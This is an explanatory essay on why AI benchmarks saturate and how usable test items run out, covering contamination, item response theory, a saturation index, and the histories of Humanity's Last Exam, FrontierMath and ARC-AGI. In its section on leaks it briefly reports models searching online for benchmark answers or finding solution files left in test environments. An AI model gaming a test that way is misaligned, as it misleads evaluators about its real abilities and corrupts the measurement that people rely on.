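# The shortage of new test problems for AI models, and the limits of an endless supply

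## What makes a test problem new and usable?

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, made up of a set of problems and a procedure for scoring the answers. Researchers compare models by giving them the same set. One problem, together with the rule for marking its answer, is called an item. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which learn from very large quantities of text and reply in text. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, an economics working paper, that benchmark scores also appear in press releases and regulatory filings. Tests of reasoning need items that a model has not encountered before and cannot yet reliably solve. As models improve, fewer problems meet both requirements.

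Nobody can observe an ability such as "mathematical reasoning" directly, so researchers use a benchmark as a proxy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the reference answer. The problems are in effect a sample from a much larger set that could have been written for the same purpose.

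A score therefore matters mainly as evidence about the rest of that larger set. If the model saw the items and their answers in training, the score loses most of its value as evidence, because the model may be recalling the answers. A test is also uninformative when every model answers every item correctly, since the scores are all the same and nobody can tell which model is stronger or how much further its ability reaches. A test that every model fails completely is no better. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, accordingly advises evaluators to check the difficulty range before they adopt a benchmark.

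### Six conditions and a museum

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for a problem that can separate strong models from weak ones: current frontier models (the most capable at a given date) cannot reliably solve it, it has a well-defined correct answer, and a person can write it with reasonable effort. Splitting "well-defined" into its parts and adding the NAAIMES guide's concerns about memorisation and relevance gives six requirements. A usable problem must be unseen, solvable, unambiguous, checkable with reasonable effort, near the limit of current models, and relevant to the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, all at the same time.

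Here is an invented test problem. A museum has nine rooms in a three-by-three grid, with a door between any two rooms that share a wall. A guard starts in the centre room and visits every room exactly once. How many different routes can the guard take? The answer is eight, because there are four choices for the first door and the guard must then follow the outer ring either clockwise or anticlockwise.

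Grid-walking puzzles are common in textbooks and on puzzle sites, so there is a fair chance that someone has already published this one with its answer. A model trained on that page could reply "eight" without tracing any routes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on famous logic and mathematics puzzles that had been altered to make them trivial. Leading models of the time did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, even where they could handle the same logic under a different description. Their errors suggested that they were relying on memory of the originals. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports its author's impression that similar mistakes are getting harder to find.

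If the guard instead starts in the middle room of the north side and the problem asks for one complete route, it has no solution. When the rooms are coloured like a chessboard with dark corners, five are dark and four are light. Every door joins a dark room to a light one, so a walk through all nine must begin in a dark room, and the north room is light. The wording contains no sign that the task is impossible. Every model would fail the item, including one that correctly replied that no route exists, and a careless writer might mistake it for a very hard problem.

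The word "different" is also ambiguous. If two routes count as the same when one is a rotation of the other, the answer drops from eight to two. If mirror images also count as the same, it drops to one, so a model that answers "one" may have reasoned correctly. Marro and colleagues argue that such faults are hardest to catch in the most advanced problems. A problem can look difficult because it needs a new insight, because the writer left something out, because the person judging it lacks some background, or because it is impossible. Somebody has to solve the problem, or come close, to know which.

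Checking can fail even when the question is clear. If the museum is enlarged to 101 rooms by 101, the number of routes from the centre is still definite, but the writer has no practical way to compute it and so has no correct answer to mark against. If the question instead asks for the patrol plan that a museum director would find most convincing, an expert has to read every answer. Writers may be tempted to set only questions that a machine can mark, and NAAIMES cautions that this pushes evaluators towards whatever is easy to score, at the expense of what they set out to measure.

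The nine-room museum is almost certainly too easy to separate frontier models in 2026. Other problems are too hard. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, 129 problems (39% of the set) were too hard for all five general-purpose models analyzed, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those problems can't yet rank the five models, but if they are sound, they can be used to test stronger ones. Comparing current models requires problems on which their scores differ. For each of the 177 problems where six models did not all score alike, the researchers correlated the scores with the same models' scores on the remaining problems. The median correlation was 0.36, so the stronger models generally did better on these problems. A problem's ability to separate stronger models from weaker ones is called its discrimination.

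Relevance is the hardest condition for a writer to judge from the item alone. Suppose the museum puzzle belongs to a test of spatial reasoning and the model may run code. A short program can try every route, and the correct answer is then evidence of programming. Bean and colleagues give a real example. Examiners for a calculator-free contest such as the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made of those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. They also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format, which a model can get wrong even when it has solved the problem. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats validity as a property of how people interpret scores, not of the test in isolation. On that view, the same museum puzzle may be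 a fair item in a test of programming and a poor one in a test of spatial reasoning.

The conditions also conflict with one another. The bigger museum makes the problem harder for models to solve and, for the same reason, harder to mark. Marro and colleagues observe that writers who make a problem longer or more complicated to raise its difficulty often add more ambiguity than real challenge.

### New instances and new families

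A problem can be "unseen" in two different senses. One is a new instance, an unseen problem that can be solved by a method already known for its kind. For example, suppose a problem asks how much change Ana gets if she buys 7 notebooks at 3 euros each and pays with a 50-euro note. If the numbers are changed to 12 notebooks at 4 euros each, perhaps nobody has ever printed that exact question, but the solver can use the same method, multiplying and then subtracting.

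In one puzzle, set in an invented number language, *tok* is 3, *tok-ri* is 6, *tok-ri-ri* is 12, *tok-su* is 4, *tok-su-su* is 5 and *tok-su-ri* is 8, and the solver must find the value of *tok-ri-su-ri*. The solver first has to work out from the examples that *ri* doubles, *su* adds one, and the endings apply from left to right. The arithmetic then gives 14. For a solver who has never seen anything like it, the puzzle belongs to a new family, a kind of problem for which there is no ready method.

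The writer of such a puzzle can easily get it wrong. If the writer leaves out *tok-su-su*, *su* could equally well mean "a third more", in which case the answer is 16. When the solver must discover the rules as well, the writer has to supply enough examples to exclude every reasonable rival rule, which makes the unambiguity condition much harder to meet.

An oddly shaped problem belongs to a new family, and its form is so unlike that of familiar problems that recalling a known method does not help. The best-known attempt to produce many such problems is the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of puzzles and games whose rules the player must infer.

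The line between the two kinds of novelty is not sharp. Ai2, an AI research institute, trained models on sets of 1,000 problems and then tested them on problems that differed from the training set in various ways. Some were harder versions from the same template, which are plainly new instances. Others required two skills that the model had practised only separately. In the most demanding case, the standard tactics failed and the model had to find another approach, which comes close to a new family. How new a problem is also depends on what the solver has practised. A model that has trained on a thousand invented number languages already has a method for the next one, so *tok-ri-su-ri* is as routine for it as the notebooks.

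### Leaks and honest solutions

A good test item can stop being useful in two ways, and scores alone don't show which has happened. The first is contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data. If someone posts the museum puzzle with its answer and the page enters the training data of the next generation of models, their correct replies no longer show that they can plan a route. The second is that models become able to solve the item without having seen it. The puzzle stays secret, but a new model traces the eight routes by itself, as does every model after it.

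Esposito and Zhang put both losses into one formula for the discriminating power *d* of an item:

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the difficulty of the item, *c* is the capability of frontier models, and *z* is the item's exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function φ has a single peak at zero, so an item discriminates best when its difficulty matches what frontier models can do, and less and less as *c* rises above θ. Secrecy keeps *z* low but does not affect *c*, so even if the museum puzzle is kept secret and *z* stays at 0, *d* still falls as models get better at planning routes. The formula is stipulated to make the reasoning explicit and was not fitted to test results. Exposure, as used here, is also broader than contamination, since it includes developers tuning their models to a benchmark's format or scoring rule.

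Secrecy is a sensible defence against leaks. To reduce contamination, NIST (2026), the American standards institute, has opened a testing programme in which developers can volunteer a model for trials on blind data inside a closed environment. Answers can also leak during the test itself. NAAIMES lists models that search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the testing environment. These leaks spoil a test item as thoroughly as contamination does, though they are not contamination in the strict sense because nothing has entered the training data. The guide recommends cutting off internet access wherever the task does not need it.

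*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 public benchmarks with 4 private ones and found no meaningful difference in how well they still separated the leading models. Four is too few to conclude that privacy has no effect, but the result is roughly what one would expect if benchmarks stop separating models largely because the models have really improved. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers also contribute by optimising for a familiar style of question, which they can do without seeing the questions themselves.

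When enough items have been lost in either way, the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that its top models score near the ceiling and nobody can tell them apart by their scores. Akhtar and colleagues, who propose a way to measure saturation from leaderboards, call it stagnation when the leading models cluster at a low score. Such a benchmark may start to distinguish between models again when a better kind of model arrives. Matching human performance isn't enough for saturation either, since models at or above human level can still differ from one another. Saturation may be good news if the items were sound and the models have mastered the task, but it doesn't show that the models are equally able. On MaScQA, an older materials-science benchmark, two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9%, but *FrontierMat* separates the same two by 18.7 points.

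### Exhausted, dearer or renewable?

So far researchers have responded to saturation by writing new tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that prominent benchmarks reached their maximum over the preceding two years, prompting a wave of successors that are already approaching their own limits. Benchmarks appear and fall "with clockwork regularity", according to the introduction to an interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

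How long this can go on is in dispute. Marro and colleagues are the most pessimistic, arguing that people can already no longer reliably produce challenging questions with verified answers. That is hard to reconcile with the 129 unsolved problems in *FrontierMat*, unless many of them turn out to be faulty. Epoch AI's essay considers only the old kind of problem obsolete, namely plain-text problems that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours. It argues that dropping any one of those features leaves plenty of room for new benchmarks, though they take more time and money to create. Others hope to renew the supply. Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic refreshes and rotating hidden subsets, and programmers can write generators that produce fresh problems indefinitely. Such generators supply new instances with very little effort, but it is much less clear whether they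 can also supply new families of problems, or items near the limit of the best models. Whether the supply of usable items is exhausted, only more expensive, or renewable by other means depends in good part on this.

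## How does the stock of usable problems shrink as models improve?

If nobody wrote new test problems, the existing ones would lose their usefulness as models improved. How quickly that happened would depend on how a problem's usefulness changes with the ability of the model attempting it. Psychologists who design exams for people have a standard tool for this, the item response curve, and the same mathematics applies to AI models.

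### The item response curve

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 48 research-level mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same, so it solved eight different problems in total.

For this reason the item response curve gives a probability. If a model has ability *c* and an item has difficulty *d*, the chance of a correct answer is

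*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and when they are equal *P* is exactly one half. The slope *a* determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. (In Esposito and Zhang's formula the letter *d* stood for an item's discriminating power. Here it is the difficulty.)

On an item with difficulty 0 and slope 2, a model of ability 0 succeeds 50% of the time and a model of ability 0.5 succeeds 73% of the time, so a modest number of such items would show which model is stronger. Two models with abilities of 2 and 2.5 are just as far apart, but they solve the item 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. That difference is very hard to see, even with a hundred such items.

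Statisticians measure the loss by the item's information, which is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). This is the square of the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability, *aP*(1 − *P*), divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, *P*(1 − *P*). Information is largest at *P* = 0.5, where *P*(1 − *P*) equals 0.25. At *P* = 0.99 the product is only 0.0099, so an item provides about one twenty-fifth as much information about a model that solves it 99% of the time as about a model that solves it half the time.

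Information adds up across items if the answers are independent, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a slope of 2, a hundred items that a model solves half the time give a standard error of 0.1. If the model solves each item 99% of the time, the tester needs about 2,500 items for the same precision. Information falls off equally on either side of 50%, so an item that a model solves 1% of the time is just as uninformative, although it may become useful later for testing a better model.

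### A thousand problems and no new ones

Now suppose a stock has 1,000 items whose difficulties follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every item has a slope of 2, and an item is usable if the model solves it between 10% and 90% of the time. That happens when the item's difficulty is within about 1.1 of the model's ability (the exact figure is half the natural logarithm of 9). The usable items therefore lie in a window about 2.2 units wide, which moves towards the difficult end of the bell curve as the model improves.

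| Ability of the model | Too easy | Usable | Too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 728 | 136 |
| 1 | 461 | 521 | 18 |
| 2 | 816 | 183 | 1 |
| 3 | 971 | 29 | 0 |

Each step removes a larger share of the remaining usable items (28%, then 65%, then 84%) because the bell curve has most of its problems in the middle and very few in the tail. The stock starts to shrink only when the best models pass the middle of the distribution. For a weak model with an ability of −1, 521 items are usable and 461 are too hard, so as models improve from −1 to 0, more problems become usable than become too easy.

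The example assumes that the distribution of difficulty stays fixed, nobody adds problems, no answers leak, and a problem that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. If writers kept adding problems of the old kind, only 2.9% of the new ones would be usable at ability 3, so restoring the original 728 would take about 25,000 new problems. Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset is a real example of a large supply of problems that weren't hard enough. According to Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, it held well over 100 million automatically generated questions and answers at the level of a bright schoolchild. Models passed 90% on it in 2023, four years after its release. If writers could instead make the whole distribution three units harder, the count would return to 728, but the example doesn't show whether they can.

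The normal distribution of difficulty is an assumption too, and it matters most for the hardest problems. A stock with more very hard problems than a normal distribution predicts would shrink more slowly. *FrontierMat*, the materials-science benchmark with many unsolved problems, may be closer to that case, provided those problems are sound.

The rate of loss also depends on the slope. With a slope of 1 the window is twice as wide, and the number of usable items falls from 972 at ability 0 to 211 at ability 3, a much gentler decline. But these shallow items give less information about a model's ability. A steep item with slope 2 has four times the peak information of a shallow one, and it still matches the shallow item's peak when the model solves it 93% of the time. So the items that best separate models of similar ability are also the ones that models outgrow fastest. If the frontier gains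 *v* units of ability a year, a steep item stays usable for about 2.2/*v* years. If a test's problems are all about equally hard, they will therefore become unusable at almost the same time.

Real models don't fit on a single scale of ability, since one may be strong in algebra and weak at reading diagrams. Researchers still find a common scale useful. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI derives general capability scores from results on many benchmarks, and acknowledges that the scores inherit most of those benchmarks' limitations. The thousand-problem example simplifies further by assuming that a single scale exists. It shows how quickly a stock of usable problems can collapse after looking healthy for a long time, but its numbers are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how many units of ability models gain on this scale in a year.

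### A saturation index for sixty benchmarks

Benchmarks rarely come with a published difficulty for each item, but they do have leaderboards, which Akhtar and colleagues used to estimate how many benchmarks can still distinguish between the best models. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and searched highly cited papers for others. They kept a benchmark from the developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them. They also required a clear scoring protocol and reasonably current results for several models, and excluded benchmarks with images. After they added some tests to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones, they had 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old.

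Their saturation index compares the lead of the top model with the uncertainty in the scores. Let *s*₁ be the best score, *s*₅ the fifth-best and *n* the number of items. The calculation has three steps:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, *R* is the lead measured in standard errors, and *S* is the index. *S* approaches 1 when the top five models' scores differ by no more than the noise, and 0 when they are far apart. To calculate SE, the researchers divided by an "effective" number of items, which they set to the square root of *n*, instead of dividing by *n* as in an ordinary standard error.

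Suppose the best model on a 10,000-item benchmark scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The effective number of items is 100. The sum in the brackets is 0.0736 + 0.09 = 0.1636, and dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.040. The lead of 0.02 is 0.49 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.245), or about 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9, so this benchmark would count as highly saturated.

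Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 fell into those two categories, 14 of them in the very high one. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, at 54.5% of those older than 60 months compared with 42.9% of those released within the past 24 months. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest.

The researchers had also expected several design choices to delay saturation, but most, such as keeping the test data private, made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers did no better than those with closed formats such as multiple choice. The 14 templated benchmarks, whose problems follow preset patterns, did not differ significantly from the 46 others. Multilingual tests seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation counts had no significant association with saturation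 after the researchers took age into account. Expert-written benchmarks did show less saturation than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, as tests that had resisted saturation.

### How firm is the count?

The researchers chose √*n* as a compromise, and that choice has a large effect on these results. In the worked example, a two-point lead on 10,000 items is half a standard error. If all 10,000 items count in full, the same lead is nearly five standard errors and the index drops almost to zero, which means the leaderboard is unsaturated. If the benchmark counts as a single item, the index is above 0.99, which means the same leaderboard is completely saturated.

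Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions because the benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full counts the largest ones would have looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The discount could also be defended because leaderboards differ in their set-up, which adds noise to published scores beyond sampling error. But the square root is a very heavy discount. Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test with 2,500 questions, had a gap of 11.4 points between the first and fifth models, and Akhtar and colleagues give it a low index of 0.22. Yet that gap is only 1.23 standard errors by their method, so under the usual 95% criterion, which their paper also sets out, the five models would still count as statistically indistinguishable. With the full question count, the gap is almost nine standard errors.

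Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive the index was to these settings. The order of the benchmarks stayed largely the same, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, but the five categories were much less stable. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when every item counted in full, 23.3% when each benchmark counted as a single item, and 48.3% when the comparison used the top three models instead of the top five. Most moves were to a neighbouring category. The ranking is therefore considerably more reliable than the figure of 29 out of 60.

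The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it measures only how closely scores bunch at the top of a leaderboard. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%, and the researchers regard it as probably stagnant. Others among the 29 may be stagnant too. The slides by Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of a stagnant benchmark that recovered.

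Test size and age are the two most consistent predictors of saturation in the study. Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, but this is partly a result of the formula. With the same scores of 92% and 90%, a benchmark of 100 items gets an index of 0.98, while one of 10,000 items gets 0.78. That difference is reasonable because small tests are worse at distinguishing models with similar scores, but it isn't evidence that models take longer to master large tests.

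The age trend is in the expected direction but is not statistically significant. It also compares different benchmarks at one time rather than following each one as it ages. The true trend could be stronger, because benchmarks that developers dropped for becoming too easy are less likely to have a current leaderboard and so to be in the sample. The figure for young benchmarks is perhaps more interesting, because on this measure more than two in five had lost much of their ability to distinguish between the best models within two years.

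Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated. At that rate, four chosen at random would all avoid high saturation about 7% of the time. So on this simple count, even if none of the four private benchmarks had been highly saturated, that would not have been convincing evidence that privacy helps. The comparison of templated and other benchmarks uses larger groups, but its *p*-value of 0.10 doesn't show that templates make no difference, because a sample this small could easily miss a real effect of moderate size.

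The study is good evidence that top scores are close together on many widely used benchmarks, including some recent ones. It is much weaker evidence for the exact share of benchmarks where this is true, or for the view that hiding a test doesn't help.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Leaderboards from one period show little about how a single test ages. Tracking that requires scores over time, which are fairly well recorded for two tests from 2025, both intended to be extremely hard.

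*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the test of that name, reports that models had already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It describes the new exam as intended to be the last closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind with broad subject coverage. Experts in dozens of subjects wrote its 2,500 questions. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%.

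Those scores were low partly because the organisers had in effect removed the questions that the models of the day found easy, so nearly all the exam's questions were too hard at the start. As the thousand-problem example suggests, a test like that should at first become more useful as models improve.

This seems to have happened. The leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used had clear gaps between the top models, and their figures imply a best score of about 38%. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5% on *All evaluations*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models. The comparison with the first scores is rough because Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions that need no image, and the exam was revised in May 2025.

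The 55.5% score was still well below the exam's nominal ceiling, but a published average doesn't show whether the questions are informative. A model could score about 50% by solving every question about half the time, in which case each question provides the maximum information. It could also get that score by always solving half the questions and never solving the rest, in which case none of them helps the tester learn more about models near that level.

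By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved the full exam to its list of legacy evaluations. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods, version 5.0 of its combined index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge. The full exam was therefore dropped from a prominent index about 21 months after its release, even though no published score was close to 100%. Scores on the smaller set will not continue the old series because the questions are different.

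### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page from the day of the announcement, lists OpenAI's o4-mini as the best model with 6.25%. Such a page is a weak source for a test result, but 6.25% is exactly three problems out of 48.

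| Date | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | 6.25% | Original, 48 problems |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original, 48 problems |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original, 48 problems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected, 43 problems |

After GPT-5 Pro's runs in 2025, AI models had together solved only nine of the 48 problems at least once. In spring 2026 Skuse reported that Epoch AI's team expected FrontierMath as a whole to saturate within a year or two. The hardest tier lasted until September, about 14 months after its launch. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

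The last step in the table probably overstates the improvement, because the problems changed in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 338 in the collection, 295 of them in the three easier tiers. A correct solution is marked wrong when the stored answer is wrong, so the old scores were probably too low. As an extreme case, suppose that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and that each fault made a correct solution count as wrong. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solved problems would then have been about 65% of the sound ones. The true figure is likely to be lower, since some faults are minor and the 42% covers every tier. An earlier, smaller repair also changed scores. According to the log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI corrected a misstated problem and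 retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

Another possible explanation for the rise is that OpenAI had seen many of the problems. The company funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, but access to the solutions should have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see. This suggests that, at least until then, the models were getting better at the mathematics. The same may not be true of GPT-6 Astra, which came later and was tested on the corrected problems.

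The pattern in the table roughly matches the item response curve for problems of similar difficulty. Scores stay low for some time, and then most of the problems leave the usable range together. With only 43 problems, the test also had little room for a few exceptionally hard ones that could have kept it useful.

Earlier mathematics benchmarks lasted longer, by Skuse's account. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, came out in 2021, and GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 92% on it. MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, also came out in 2021. Early models scored about 5% on it and an average computer-science PhD student about 40%, but o1 reached 94.8% in 2024. Skuse concludes that new benchmarks are less and less likely to last more than a year before they saturate. Tier 4 nearly fits that pattern, but Humanity's Last Exam doesn't, since the leading model still missed almost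 half of its text questions more than a year and a half after the exam's release.

New models may soon add no results to either series. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, names nine evaluations from the company's charts, and neither full test is among them. One of the nine is the Artificial Analysis index, so the smaller HLE-Diamond set may still have counted toward a combined score.

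### When saturation means mastery

A worn-out test doesn't always need to be replaced with a harder one. If someone wants to know whether a model can do school arithmetic, a nearly perfect score on a sound test shows that it can. But many of the saturated benchmarks may not be sound, since Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Their slides describe saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a model's ability has been resolved.

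Even a sound test with an average score near 100% can hide failures, because most benchmarks count each answer separately. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. On single attempts, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, which would normally count as saturation. When models got credit for a group only if they succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and all four versions, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

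Some drop is inevitable under stricter marking, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The types of error are more informative than the drop itself. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. The models had come much closer to mastering some of the exam's skills than others, which the overall score of 96% to 98% didn't show. The researchers chose these prompts partly because people would be surprised to see a frontier model fail, so the prompts are not a fair sample of everyday tasks. But they do show that a test can be nearly useless for ranking models by their average scores and still contain a skill that the models haven't mastered.

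## Can people keep inventing oddly shaped problems that models fail?

When writers run out of hard problems of a familiar kind, they can invent a new kind. If no model has a ready method for it, every model may fail even a short, simple problem. But people may not be able to keep doing this forever. Once a new form is published, developers can imitate it and train models on the imitations, so it soon stops being new. As models improve, there are also fewer tasks left that people can do and models can't. Designers tend to look for tasks similar to ones they already know models fail, and each new form has to be more elaborate than the last.

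This argument rests partly on evidence and partly on guesswork. The ARC-AGI tests are the best way to check it, because they have had three versions since 2019, each made in response to what models could do at the time.

### A grid and a hidden rule

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the tests to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). A task typically shows two to six pairs of grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the rule, which differs from task to task, and apply it to a new grid.

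Here is an invented example on grids of five cells by five. In one pair, a red cell moves from the top row to the bottom row of the same column. This could mean that red cells fall or that the whole grid turns upside down. In another pair, a red cell moves from the second row to the bottom row. Turning the grid over would have put it in the fourth row, so it must be falling. The last pair has a red cell at the top of a column and a grey cell in the fourth row. The grey cell stays put, and the red one stops just above it. The solver then gets a column with red cells in the first and second rows and a grey cell in the fifth. The red cells should end up in the third and fourth rows, although no example showed one red cell landing on another.

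The designers aim for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". If ordinary people can solve a task, its examples are clear enough to lead to a solution without specialist knowledge. A model's failure is then much harder to blame on a faulty problem.

For version 2, the designers tested directly whether people could solve the tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that about 400 members of the public tried 1,417 candidate tasks, with nine or ten people attempting each task on average. A task qualified only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. Participants spent about 2.3 minutes on each task, and none of the demographic details they reported was clearly related to their performance. According to AI Engineer's notes on a talk by ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, the team rented computers and tested everyone in person to keep the tasks from leaking.

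ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each task. It doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. If only one person in five can solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 62%, so the task would probably qualify. "Easy for humans" is therefore a generous description of some tasks, though all of them are feasible for people without special training.

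Version 1 of the ARC-AGI test remained hard for models for about five years. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, an overview of the second version, reports little progress on the first until late 2024, even though developers had scaled up base language models 50,000-fold. Progress then came from methods that let a system adapt to each task while working on it. For version 2, the designers removed evaluation tasks that a brute-force search could solve and wrote new ones around known weaknesses. Models had trouble with symbols that stood for something, with several rules that interacted, and with rules that changed with context.

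Version 2 came out on 24 March 2025, and eWeek lists launch scores between 0.0% and 1.3% for models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's public contest, which drew 1,455 teams, reached 24%. Commercial models improved faster. A copy of ARC Prize's 2025 results on Longterm Wiki gives 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54% for the company Poetiq's system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By 9 June 2026, less than 15 months after the launch, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, above ARC Prize's goal of 85%.

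### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaced the grid puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) explains that human game designers built each one by hand and that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. Players have to try actions to learn how the game responds and what counts as winning, then apply what they learned to harder levels. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games in the technical report.

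The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person. If a person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *m*, the model's score for that level is

(*h* / *m*)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions penalises models that try everything until something works. At launch, the human action count, *h*, came from the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize was using the easier standard of the median among people who completed the level. But even if the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, the change could at most quadruple a score.

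Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%. After ARC Prize rescored the models in April, Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, and two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model.

In September GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the two runs was the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and that a model carries forward only what it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

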